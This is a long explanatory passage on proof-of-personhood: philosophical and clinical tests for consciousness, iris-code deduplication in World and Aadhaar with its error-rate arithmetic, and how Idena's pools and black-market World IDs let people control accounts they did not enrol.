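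This makes buying tokens a gamble, which should lower their price. It can't stop someone from willingly selling the real token or handing it over out of fear. Ford described the machine's design as unfinished. A touch shows that contact occurred and a closed hall shows that a body was present, but neither shows whether the person agreed, who they are, or who will be using the token a week later.

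## Testing for a conscious mind

A guard at the door of a pseudonym party can see that each attendee has a body. But votes and equal payments are for people who can make decisions, which takes a mind. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can know that another person has a mind. Since 2006, doctors have run experiments on a practical version of this question with patients who seem unconscious.

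### The problem of other minds

People know many of their own thoughts and feelings directly, but have to learn about anyone else's from what that person says and does. The problem of other minds is how anyone can then know that other people have thoughts and feelings at all. Better instruments wouldn't remove this problem. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, judged telepathy "no better than the telephone", because anyone who came to share a friend's experience would be having their own experience, not the friend's. Even an oracle that could read minds would therefore rely on evidence. It could still know that someone else has a mind, since a lack of direct knowledge doesn't imply a lack of knowledge, as an earlier version of that entry points out.

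A sceptic can doubt whether a particular person feels what she seems to feel, or whether anyone else has a mind at all. A verifier can ignore the second doubt because it applies equally to every applicant, and so gives no reason to admit one and refuse another. The verifier still needs a way to tell an applicant with a mind from something without one, and the three traditional answers to the problem of other minds differ in how much they help with that.

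John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people probably have feelings, because they have bodies like his and act in ways that, in his own case, feelings cause. Critics object that nobody could check the conclusion, and that the argument generalises from a single case, like someone who opens one parcel, finds a book and decides that all parcels contain books. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, replies that a good analogy can support a conclusion from one instance, though he accepts that the argument has other difficulties.

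Alec Hyslop's revision of the argument matters most to a verifier. He accepts that similar behaviour can have different causes, but holds that similar causes have similar effects. If certain physical states of one person's body produce her experiences, the same states in another body should produce similar ones. On this version, a living human body in a normal waking state is good evidence of a mind, and behaviour alone is much weaker evidence. The argument supports no conclusion about an applicant the verifier knows only through text.

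Robert Pargetter argued instead that other minds are the best explanation of how people behave. Nobody observes electrons either, but physicists believe in them because they explain the results of experiments better than the alternatives do. One alternative to other minds that Pargetter considered is that God controls everyone else like puppets, which few people would find a better explanation. David Chalmers thinks this argument is about as good a solution to the problem of other minds as anyone will find.

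This kind of argument is strong only when rival explanations are weak. There is no serious rival when two people talk face to face, but in a typed chat a program could have written the messages, and judges often mistake language models for people. The verifier can't tell from the text which explanation is better. Andrew Melnyk also argues that behaviour wouldn't be enough without what people know from their own case, so this answer may depend on the analogy after all.

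Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned the assumption that a mind is something hidden behind behaviour. He distinguished symptoms from criteria. A raised pulse is a symptom of pain, because experience has shown that the two go together. Groaning and clutching a burnt hand is more like a criterion, because someone who didn't see its connection to pain wouldn't have understood the word "pain". On this view, a verifier who sees a woman's burn and hears her groan can say that she is in pain without guessing at a hidden cause. But an actor can groan too, so the criterion doesn't guarantee the pain, and philosophers still disagree about what it does establish. A remote verifier also doesn't see the circumstances, such as the hot pan that burned her.

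### A silent patient

Behaviour can suggest a mind that isn't there, as a chatbot's may, and it can be absent when a mind is present. *Pondering Personhood* (Martensen, 2009) describes a teenager Martensen calls Caleb, whom he met as a medical student at Dartmouth in 1973. Caleb lay paralysed on a ventilator for months and didn't react to voices, pinches or ammonia. Only his pupils responded, shrinking when a doctor shone a light into them. Recordings of his brain's electrical activity showed nothing specific, and the doctors couldn't tell whether his cortex was working.

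About nine months after he entered hospital, his fingers and toes twitched, and within weeks he was talking. He remembered his mother crying, and the Red Sox sweeping a four-game series against the Yankees over the Fourth of July, long after his collapse. His neurologists' best guess was an extreme form of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves.

Doctors now sort such patients by what they do at the bedside:

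| Condition | What doctors see |
| --- | --- |
| Coma | The eyes stay closed, and nobody can wake the patient |
| Unresponsive wakefulness (formerly "vegetative state") | The eyes open and the patient has periods of wakefulness, but shows no sign of awareness |
| Minimally conscious state | Signs of awareness that come and go but that doctors can reproduce, such as following an object with the eyes |
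| Locked-in syndrome | The patient is aware but almost completely paralysed, and may communicate by moving the eyes |

These categories describe behaviour, and doctors often apply them wrongly. According to *Consensus on covert awareness* (2025), an expert consensus study, misdiagnosis rates can reach nearly 40% when the assessment isn't sensitive enough. Even a careful examination can't detect awareness in someone who is unable to move.

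### Imagining tennis

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues tried to test for awareness without relying on movement. They put a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state into a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis. A region involved in planning movement became active. When they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, regions involved in navigation became active. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

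Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered these patterns automatically. Owen and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that awareness was still the simplest explanation. The activity had lasted about 30 seconds at a time, until the next instruction, which is long for an automatic reaction to a word. This is the argument from best explanation again, applied to a brain scan instead of a conversation.

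The neurologist Lionel Naccache raised a different objection, reported in The Psychologist. The scans had found no damage to the pathways that control movement, so he asked why the woman didn't move deliberately if she was conscious. Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University later found evidence that could explain this. In such patients, the brain regions responsible for higher thought appear to have lost contact with those that control the muscles. Neurologists call the condition cognitive motor dissociation.

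Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 54 patients in 2010. Five could produce the patterns on request, and bedside examination had found no awareness in two of them. One man, with whom nobody had been able to communicate at the bedside, then used the two tasks to answer questions about his family, imagining tennis for one answer and his house for the other. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and his scans showed no usable answer to the sixth. Guessing would get all five right about one time in 32.

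### How often the scans and the bedside disagree

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), combined results from 353 adults at six centres. Yelena Bodien and colleagues tested them with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp that record the brain's electrical activity) or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of these tests.

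The other 112 patients did respond at the bedside, which showed that they could follow commands. Only 43 of them (38%) also responded on a scan, so the scans missed 62%. Moving a finger on request takes a moment, but a scan requires the patient to repeat a mental task for minutes, and a tired or sedated patient may lose track. If the scans also missed 62% of the silent patients who could follow commands, then about 65% of all the silent patients could do so. Nobody knows whether the two groups are alike in this way, but a negative scan is poor evidence that a patient is not conscious.

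Claassen's team has since tried to turn detection into communication. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), the researchers played a beeping tone to 41 unresponsive patients within days of a brain injury and asked them to change its pitch by trying to open and close their hands. A computer adjusted the tone in response to their EEG as they tried. About one in three succeeded, including every patient already identified by a separate examination as covertly following commands. The others who succeeded may be patients whom that examination missed, or their apparent control may have come from random fluctuations in the EEG.

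### Responses to commands that nobody gave

Random fluctuations are a serious problem for these tests because they can look like responses to commands. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published methods for finding such responses in EEG. They ran the methods on recordings from 974 hospital patients who had received no commands, as if someone had given commands at set times. Seven methods found responses in 0% to 6.9% of patients, but the other three found them in 13.8%, 22.2% and 23.3%. Results were similar in another 730 patients. Many of these people were presumably conscious, but they can't have been following commands that nobody gave.

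Repeating a test makes this worse. One method flagged 14.1% of patients after one run and 62.9% after seven. Two methods also detected responses in pure electronic noise, one of them in 38.4% of 500 noise recordings. A remote verifier that relied on that method would often have accepted recorded noise as evidence of a conscious mind.

The method that produced the most false positives on noise was a rebuilt version of an entry rule from *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), a trial of imagined movement. The trial reported significant results in 73.8% of its patients. Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that they had to depart from some of the published choices, and that the trial used the rule only to decide who went on to further training. When they added the trial's own check against chance, false positives fell from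 22.2% to 2.3%. But a second version, written from the same publication, gave very different results from the first, mostly because of one choice missing from the publication.

False positives probably don't fully explain the evidence for covert awareness. Claassen's earlier method was among the seven better ones, and patients whom his team identifies as covertly following commands are more likely to recover, which we wouldn't expect if the results were noise. Gorenshtein and colleagues also corrected a statistical error in one of the three faulty methods. The corrected method flagged only 0.8% of new patients who had received no commands, and still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements.

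Even an error-free result shows only that somebody followed an instruction, not what their experience is like. *Can she hear me?* (2026) is an article about whether these patients suffer.

### Measuring the echo of a magnetic pulse

A test that depends on following instructions will miss anyone who is deaf, confused, or asleep and dreaming. In 2013, Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which avoids this problem because the patient doesn't have to do anything. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the brain, and EEG electrodes record how the disturbance spreads. Researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses, which removes most of the background activity.

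They then turn the response into a grid, with a row for each location in the cortex and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if the pulse had a clear effect there at that moment, and 0 if it didn't. A compression algorithm, similar to the one that shrinks a zip file, counts how many different patterns it needs to rebuild the grid. The index is

PCI = C × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where C is the number of patterns, L is the number of cells, and H measures how evenly the grid is divided between ones and zeros. Dividing by L × H makes a random grid score about 1. In deep sleep, the pulse tends to produce either a local response or a simple wave that looks much the same everywhere, and both compress well, so the score is low. In a waking brain, different regions respond in different ways at different times, and the score is higher.

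Using the score to detect consciousness requires a cutoff. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set one using recordings from 150 people who could say what they had experienced, 102 of them healthy and 48 with brain injuries. Some recordings came from people who were awake, or who had been dreaming or under ketamine and described experiences afterwards. Others came from people in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics who reported no experiences when they woke. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the two groups of recordings without error.

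The researchers then applied the cutoff to patients who couldn't report their experiences. It classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious, missing a far smaller share than Bodien's scans did, though the patients were different. It also classed 9 of 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness as conscious. These nine may have had experiences that no doctor could see, or the cutoff may not work for brains as badly damaged as theirs. There is no independent record of their experience to show which explanation is right.

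The cutoff also depends on what people report. Someone who had experiences under an anaesthetic and forgot them would be counted as unconscious, which would shift the cutoff. The researchers accept a volunteer's report because they already believe that people like themselves have minds. They use the index to extend that belief to patients who can't speak, but the index can't justify the belief.

### How far the tests reach

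The extension becomes harder to defend as the subject becomes less like the people used to set the threshold. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, *Can We Measure Consciousness with Dr Tim Bayne*, the philosopher Tim Bayne compared the ideal test to a thermometer that could be pointed at any substance. PCI is more like one that works on adult human brains. An infant's brain, or an octopus's, might produce a different score for the same degree of consciousness, and neither animal nor infant could report its experiences to help researchers set a cutoff.

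*Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) reviews the proposed tests and concludes that most are of limited use and that none exists for many of the populations where a test matters most. According to the review, progress in AI, in neural organoids (clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory) and in xenobots (tiny living machines built from animal cells) has made the need for tests more pressing. A test that requires holding a magnetic coil against the skull cannot be run on a computer program, and researchers have not agreed on an equivalent measurement.

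### Why systems check bodies instead

Even if a service had a perfect consciousness meter, it shouldn't make consciousness a condition of holding an account. Most people spend part of every night in dreamless sleep, and the rule would close their accounts. A patient in a coma is still the person who enrolled, although someone else may have to act for her.

Passing a test for consciousness also wouldn't prove that an account belongs to a unique human. Someone who passed on Monday could pass again on Tuesday under another name, because she would still be conscious. The test wouldn't necessarily show how many minds were present either, as disputes over joined and divided brains suggest.

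If a PCI session took an hour, one machine running eight hours a day would need more than 340 years to test a million people. An index that made no errors in 150 people could still have a true error rate of about 2%, or up to 20,000 wrong results per million. The service would also have to trust whoever ran the machine, since a clinic could send in a recording of somebody else's brain.

Working systems look for a living human body and assume that it has a mind. Hyslop's version of the argument from analogy supports this assumption, which is wrong for relatively few people, mainly patients who have permanently lost consciousness. Enrolling one of these patients does little harm unless somebody else uses the account. A consciousness test at enrolment wouldn't prevent that misuse if the account holder lost consciousness later.

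A body is also easier to recognise on a second visit than a mind, because its fingerprints and irises differ from everyone else's and change little over the years. A PCI score is a single number between 0 and 1 that millions of people would share.

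## Checking that the person has not enrolled before

An issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled, because someone who returns for a second account is as much a live human as a newcomer, and her eye or fingerprint doesn't show whether she has enrolled before. This comparison is much harder than unlocking a phone, where software compares one face with one stored pattern.

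The search can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, the software takes two different people for the same person, so the issuer refuses a newcomer. In a false non-match, the software fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before, so the issuer gives that person a second account.

### From an eye to a credential

Once World's Orb has checked for a living body, it photographs both eyes in infrared light. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of World's 2023 white paper, describes how the pictures lead to a decision:

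1. A model labels each pixel as pupil, iris, eyelash and so on. Software rejects pictures that are blurred or show too little of the iris.
2. Software unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle, which cancels out changes in the size of the pupil and the distance to the camera.
3. Filters examine the texture at each point of a grid and record two bits there. The bits form the iris code, and a second string, the mask, marks the ones that eyelids or lashes have spoiled.
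4. Software compares the new code with every stored code by working out the share of usable bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance.
5. If that share is below a set threshold for someone already enrolled, World refuses the newcomer. Otherwise it stores the code.

After a successful check, the public key from the newcomer's phone is added to a list of verified humans on the Ethereum blockchain, according to WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*.

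Each eye's code has 12,800 bits. Suppose the masks leave 10,000 of them usable. If 2,000 of those differ, the distance is 0.20, which is typical of one eye photographed on two visits weeks apart. Codes from different eyes agree only by chance, so about half the bits differ. A tilted head shifts the whole code, so software tries 31 slightly rotated versions and keeps the smallest distance, which lowers the average for different eyes to 0.45. The white paper puts the chance that two different eyes come out below 0.38 at 1.6 in 10 million, and reports that two pictures of the same eye are generally below 0.3. The threshold is set between those two values.

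### Who holds the codes

Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, originally ran the search on its own server. In May 2024, World split the codes into secret shares and deleted the earlier store, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin open sources multi-party computation system*.

In a simple form of secret sharing, software hides a bit with the value 1 by picking two random numbers, say 40,000 and 11,000, and then a third, 14,537, so that the sum of all three leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 65,536. Three parties each get one number, which looks random on its own. They can then calculate with their shares and learn whether two codes match without seeing either code.

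*Large-Scale MPC* (2024), by Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, describes World's more elaborate version, in which three parties hold shares of the codes. Any two could recover the codes by pooling their shares, so privacy depends on at least two of them staying honest. The design also assumes that every party runs the agreed calculation, because one that departed from it might be able to hide a match.

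World replaced this system in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the blockchain firm Nethermind and three universities, Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and Berkeley, now run the computers, and Tools for Humanity and the World Foundation do not. The computers output only whether there was a match.

By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million of the more than 39 million people who had joined (World Foundation, 2026). Checking both of a new person's eyes in 31 rotations against 18 million people takes about 1.1 billion comparisons. The hardware that Bloemen and colleagues tested could do that in about a quarter of a second.

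Even if every comparison is correct, someone can get two credentials by opening two enrolments at once, as *BioBind* describes. Neither search finds her because she isn't on the list yet. The remedy is to discard any result if the list has changed since the search began. Programming errors can also let people enrol twice. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025), a review of part of World's code, listed a missing check on one number that "allows multiple sign-ups".

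### How false refusals grow

Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f. With N people enrolled, a newcomer avoids refusal only if all N comparisons come out right. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of a wrongful refusal is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

where the approximation holds as long as N × f is small. With 18 million people enrolled and an illustrative f of one in a billion, it is 1.8%. With 8 billion enrolled, the same software would refuse practically every newcomer. To keep the figure at 1% for 8 billion people, f would have to be about 1.25 in a trillion. Even then, an issuer that enrolled everyone alive would wrongly refuse about 40 million people along the way.

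In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, John Daugman, who developed iris codes, asks a stricter question about how large a population can get before it is more likely than not that at least two people in it falsely match. This is a version of the birthday problem, in which a group needs only 23 people before two of them probably share a birthday. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the limit is roughly √(1.386/f), where f is the chance that two strangers falsely match. Face recognition that confuses one pair of strangers in 1,000 reaches the limit at 38 people. Even at one pair in a trillion, the limit is only about 1.2 million. An issuer should worry about this limit only if it can't correct an occasional mistake.

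Irises distinguish people far better than faces do because their texture is more random. Neighbouring bits in an iris code tend to agree, so Daugman's 2,048-bit code has only as much randomness as about 245 coin tosses. But the chance of getting less than 30% heads in 245 tosses is below one in a billion, so the codes of two different eyes almost never differ in less than 30% of their bits. Software can therefore accept two pictures as the same eye even when many bits disagree.

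Testing such small error rates is difficult, because a single person listed under two names will look like a false match. Daugman mentions paid student volunteers who changed their names so that they could enrol again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided the problem by comparing 315,000 iris images with 3.9 million from a population far away and in different occupations, 1.2 trillion comparisons in all. Its results for single eyes were close to Daugman's predictions:

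| Share of bits allowed to differ | False matches, Daugman's prediction | False matches, NIST's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 33% | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 30% | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
| 28% | 1 in 92 billion | 1 in 40 billion |

At the measured rates, an issuer with 18 million people enrolled would refuse nearly every newcomer at a threshold of 33% and about 0.9% of them at 30%. World's codes are longer, so this table can't be used to work out its thresholds. Daugman calculates that if both eyes had to match at 29%, the population would have to reach about 12 billion before a false match became more likely than not. NIST's trial doesn't test that figure. Daugman gets it by multiplying the rates for the two eyes, based on evidence that a person's left and right irises are almost completely independent.

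False matches would be more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Daugman finds that iris texture carries between about 225 and 265 bits of randomness, depending on ethnic group, with 228 bits in a database of West African irises. By his figures, false matches at a fixed threshold are about 58 times as common at 225 bits as at 265. An error rate measured on people from one part of the world can therefore be misleading for people from another.

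### Why stricter matching helps cheats

An issuer can reduce false matches by requiring two codes to be closer before it treats them as one person's. But two pictures of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because the light, the pupil and the eyelashes vary, so a stricter threshold also lets more repeat visitors through. At any given threshold, the chance of missing a repeat visitor doesn't depend on the size of the list, since she has only her own earlier record to match. Honest newcomers have more records to match by accident as the list grows, so the issuer has to keep tightening the threshold to protect them, and each time more repeat visitors get through.

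Allowing fewer false alarms lets more repeat visitors through, and how many more depends on how much of the body the scanner records. In results updated in May 2026, NIST tested one company's iris software with 500,000 people enrolled. When NIST lowered the false alarm rate from one per 100 searches to one per 1,000, the share of repeat visitors the software missed rose from 0.51% to 0.61% with both eyes scanned, and from 1.2% to 11.3% with only one.

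Error rates also depend on how the system combines the two eyes. In World's white paper, the conservative guess for outdoor use is a false-match rate of one in a million per eye and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. If a match on either eye is enough to refuse someone, strangers match about twice in a million comparisons, and with 18 million people enrolled almost no newcomer gets in. If both eyes must match, the false-match rate drops to one in a trillion, and only about 0.8% of newcomers would be refused even with 8 billion enrolled. But a repeat visitor then gets through if the software misses either eye, which happens about 1% of the time, compared with about once in 40,000 visits if a match on either eye were enough to refuse her. The white paper concludes that a system for billions must require both eyes to match.

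A cheat needs only one false non-match, and can try to cause it. Published error rates mostly describe people who weren't trying to avoid a match. When BioBind tested face recognition on people who deliberately changed their appearance, 1.8% of repeat enrolments got through. At that rate, a cheat has a 60% chance of success within 50 tries, so BioBind relies on staff at the enrolment station to limit attempts. An issuer could also watch for repeated matches to the same stored record, but if its computers disclose only "match" or "no match", they have to be specifically designed to count those repeats.

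### What the operators and their critics measured

World tested its own algorithm on 2.5 million pairs of images from 303 people and found no errors. It also states a false-match rate of one in 40 trillion, which would give a newcomer a 0.02% chance of being wrongly refused even with 8 billion people enrolled. But a test of 2.5 million pairs with no errors can't rule out an error rate of one in a million. The published figure seems to come from a model, because squaring the white paper's rate of 1.6 in 10 million, which assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent, gives one in 39 trillion. The prediction may well be right, since Daugman's held up over a trillion comparisons, but a test on 303 people can't confirm it. The images came from volunteers and paid participants in dedicated sessions rather than ordinary sign-ups, and World accepts in its white paper that larger and more diverse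 tests are needed.

NIST tests the software independently of the companies that write it. In a 2018 report on 46 algorithms and about 700,000 images collected in the field, NIST found that the best algorithm missed 0.67% of people when set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 searches of a database of 160,000 people, whereas World reported no misses. The field images may be worse than the Orb's, but they are closer to what an issuer gets from a busy queue.

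The largest working example is Aadhaar, India's system of 12-digit identity numbers, which people need for welfare payments and many services. It compares each newcomer's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, about 1.4 billion people by Daugman's account. In January 2012, when 84 million people had enrolled, the agency that runs Aadhaar reported that the search missed 0.035% of duplicates (UIDAI 2012). Slides by the agency's head of technology, Srikanth Nadhamuni, gave a false-match figure of 0.057% of newcomers.

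Critics at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, used the formula above to check whether the refusals were consistent with the system's specified accuracy. At the specified rate of about 1.2 false matches per trillion comparisons, at most 0.0097% of newcomers should have falsely matched somebody. The measured share was about 0.058%, six times as high. If the implied rate per comparison stayed the same as enrolment grew to 1.4 billion people, more than 0.9% of newcomers would falsely match somebody. UIDAI had said that its system would scale to the whole population, but that depended on lowering the rate or reviewing many more cases by hand.

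The 0.035% miss rate is harder to check because UIDAI can measure misses only with duplicates it already knows about. An undetected duplicate looks like two people. According to Nadhamuni's slides, the known duplicates also seemed to have better images than the general population, which would make the search look more reliable than it is. Most of the people behind them weren't trying to hide, either. In Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal*, an official said that only about 10% of the people rejected as duplicates were consciously cheating. Others had enrolled again because they thought it would bring their number sooner.

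### Identical twins

Daugman estimates that about 1% of people have an identical twin, and reports that the face recognition programs NIST tested completely failed to tell such twins apart. A system that compared only faces or only DNA would reject many people as duplicates because their twin had already enrolled.

Iris codes differ as much between identical twins as between strangers. They differ just as much between one person's left and right eyes, even though both eyes grew from the same genes. Recording irises therefore gave Aadhaar a better way to separate twins than relying on photographs.

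### People the scanner cannot read

Some people are born without irises, and others lose their eyes or hands or wear down their fingerprints through manual work. UIDAI found that its biometric search could not identify 0.14% of people. At that rate, it would fail to identify about 118,000 of the 84 million people enrolled in 2012, and almost 2 million of 1.4 billion.

According to UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, staff searched for duplicates among people who could not provide biometrics by using details such as names, and checked them by hand for fraud. This lets them enroll, but a name is much easier to change than an iris. Granting exceptions easily attracts people who pretend to need one, while never granting them excludes people because of a disability.

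Axios reported that by April 2026, World also let people validate themselves with a selfie or a government document. Someone who can't use the Orb could choose one of these, but a selfie is less accurate than a scan of both irises in a search of millions of people, and a document check catches a reused document more easily than a person who enrolls again with a different one.

### Appealing a refusal

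Suppose a million people apply, 1% of them for a second time, and the software wrongly refuses 1.8% of newcomers. It would turn away nearly all of the 10,000 repeat applicants, but also about 17,800 people who had never enrolled. Almost two thirds of the refusals would be mistakes, so staff couldn't treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

Aadhaar sends possible duplicates to human reviewers. UIDAI expected to review about 570 a day when a million people were enrolling daily, and said that after review only a negligible number of legitimate residents were wrongly denied. A reviewer can compare two files and see that one shows a man of 70 and the other a woman of 20.

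If a newcomer's code matches an existing one, an issuer that stores no names or pictures has no other record to compare her with. Scanning her again may help if two strangers' codes were barely close enough to match, but it also gives a cheat a second chance. World's white paper described options for people to keep their own encrypted images, mainly so that a better algorithm could recompute their codes later. People without stored images would have to return to an Orb. Until the old codes are replaced, software has to check newcomers against them by the old method, so its errors persist alongside those of the new one.

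### Two correct registers, one person

Someone with French and Italian nationality can have an entry in each country's register without lying, even if each state has searched its own list perfectly. If a website accepts a credential from either state, she can open two accounts there, because her two credentials produce different one-use markers.

The website could ask a user for her name and date of birth, but she would lose her anonymity, and two people can share both. France and Italy could instead compare their registers, which cover about 68 million and 59 million people. That takes some 4,000 trillion comparisons. At one false match per trillion, software would wrongly pair about 4,000 French residents with Italian strangers, and officials would have to resolve these errors. Covering all 27 EU member states would mean comparing registers for 351 pairs of countries. The registers would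 also need to hold the same kind of biometric data, and many people would object to a search that links every state's records.

Cryptography can reduce the loss of privacy. BioBind cites xDup, which lets organisations search for approximately matching records without merging their lists. But the states would still have to agree on what to do with a true match, because a dual national is entitled to both records. They might require both credentials to use the same secret, so that a website would see the same marker from both.

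The same problem arises when someone enrols with two private issuers. The version of World ID released in 2026 lets independent developers create their own credentials alongside the Orb's. A website that accepts several kinds must either link each person's credentials to a single holder or choose one issuer and turn away everyone that issuer hasn't enrolled. If it accepts five issuers that never compare their lists, it can guarantee only that nobody has more than five accounts, even if each issuer's search for duplicates is flawless.

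## Keeping the account in the hands of the person who enrolled

Even if an issuer enrols a person correctly, a later valid signature from their account shows only that someone or something used their key. Enrolment therefore can't establish who controls the account afterwards.

The person who enrolled can lose control of the account in several ways. She can sell it to someone who expects to keep it, or rent it out while remaining the official holder. A thief can take it without her knowledge. Someone with power over her, such as a husband, an employer or a police officer, can make her hand it over or use it as instructed. She may also choose to let software act for her, which many services now welcome.

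### Idena's timed puzzles

The cryptocurrency network Idena launched in August 2019 to give every person one vote and an equal share of its new coins. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers the network from its launch to a crisis in May 2022.

To get an account, people had to solve six puzzles during the same two minutes, at a time announced in advance. To keep it, they had to do this again every one to three weeks. Each puzzle, made by members, showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a story. Full "human" status required four successful sessions in a row. Bots didn't pass during the study, though models have since become much better at such tasks. Because everyone solved the puzzles at once, few people could keep more than one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few very quick people managed two and that three was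 very rare.

Members earned coins for passing a session and for running a node, a computer that helps operate the network. Idena locked 20% of these earnings inside the account. Anyone with the key could withdraw the locked coins, but doing so closed the account. This made accounts hard to sell, because a seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's money and then empty the account. The buyer would also have needed someone to solve puzzles every few weeks. Idena largely avoided a trade in accounts during these years.

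### People who passed the test for pay

As Idena grew past 6,000 accounts, its public ledger showed groups of accounts sending their earnings to one address at the same moment. The money then went to exchanges and never came back. Modified copies of Idena's software also appeared that let people solve the puzzles but hid the key from them. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about running a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who were paid in local currency to take part in the sessions or find others to do so.

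Ohlhaver and colleagues call these operators puppeteers. Some of the people the puppeteers hired never had their keys, and others had keys but didn't know what they were for.

An operator's profit could be large. Between January 2020 and May 2022, an account earned a median of $14 per session for about 15 minutes of work. Median income was about $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, so an operator who paid those rates would have spent about 55 cents per session in Russia or 18 cents in Indonesia, plus the cost of recruiting people and running the computers.

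Not every pool exploited its members. Keeping a node online day and night was a nuisance, and so was exchanging the coins for local money, so someone who understood this might sensibly give a trusted friend the key and split the proceeds. But the ledger would show a batch of one-way payments to one address whether or not the pool was exploitative.

Idena added watermarks to the puzzles, partly to alert people who didn't understand that they were working for a pool, but few seem to have noticed or cared. One operator complained in the community chat that somebody had stolen the pool's balance. From the ledger, it appeared that a participant had obtained their own key and taken both the locked savings and the pool's earnings.

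In March 2021, the community stopped trying to suppress pools and introduced delegation, which let accounts openly join a pool that ran one node for all of them. If a node cost $2 per session to run, an operator with 500 accounts would save $998 per session by running one node instead of 500. The operator didn't need the members' keys, but received all their rewards to share or keep, and could close their accounts and take the locked savings. In return, each pool had only one vote, whatever its size.

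Pools grew quickly after that. The share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% in June 2021 to 27% in May 2022, a month after the network peaked at 15,778 accounts. Large pools earned more per account because they kept their nodes running all the time.

| Accounts on 7 May 2022 | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
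| In small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2% |

### Tracing the pools

Delegation made the pools visible, but it didn't show whether their operators also held the members' keys. Ohlhaver and colleagues went through the ledger by hand for all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for four signs:

- Many accounts joined the pool, or closed, at the same moment or one right after another.
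- Accounts sent the operator everything they had earned before joining, when the operator had presumably done nothing for them yet.
- When an account closed, its locked savings went to the operator.
- The operator kept the rewards instead of passing them on, and often sent them to an exchange.

All 31 pools showed this pattern, with minor exceptions in two. Some pools also sent each other money, and counting each such group as one owner reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate participants in the network. In May 2022, these 23 controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

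The first two signs are the strongest evidence, because an account can't join a pool or send away its own coins unless someone uses its key. The other two are weaker, because delegation let operators keep rewards and close accounts without any keys. The 40% figure probably understates key sharing, because it leaves out 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts, which held another 21.5% of the network, and any group that never declared itself a pool.

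The evidence that the members were puppets is less direct. Operators who controlled about 14% of the accounts admitted paying people to attend the sessions. For the rest, Ohlhaver and colleagues rely largely on the absence of advertisements for key-keeping services, lawsuits and complaints from members, which they would expect to find if thousands of informed people had trusted strangers with their money. But someone in Indonesia who was content with a small cash payment would have had little reason to complain in Idena's chat. The ledger can't show what people understood, whether they agreed, or how much cash they received. The operator of one Egyptian pool posted a video of children taking part, but it is unclear whether the children received money or thought they were playing a game.

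Two of the three researchers hold Idena's coins, and one of them, Nikulin, is a founder. Their findings are embarrassing for the network, but they also support the redesign that followed in May 2022, when Idena began tying rewards to locked savings. Idena is also a single small network that paid its members in cash. A website that only let accounts post would have attracted fewer puppeteers.

The case does show that a check can work and still fail to achieve its purpose. A real person was behind nearly every account at every session, yet a few dozen operators ended up controlling two fifths of the network.

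### World IDs for $30

Outright sales are simpler and leave less evidence. In May 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World (then Worldcoin) had not opened sign-ups, were paying as little as $30 for credentials based on iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. According to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), Worldcoin admitted to "a few hundred instances" in which someone had paid people to sign up and the verified ID had gone to a third party's app.

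That is a tiny share of the 1.7 million people who had signed up by then, but it covers only the sales the company noticed. A sold credential works exactly like any other, and an Orb that scanned the seller's eyes correctly would record no error. EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project* reported that the critic ZachXBT has since alleged that a black market in verified accounts undermined the project's purpose.

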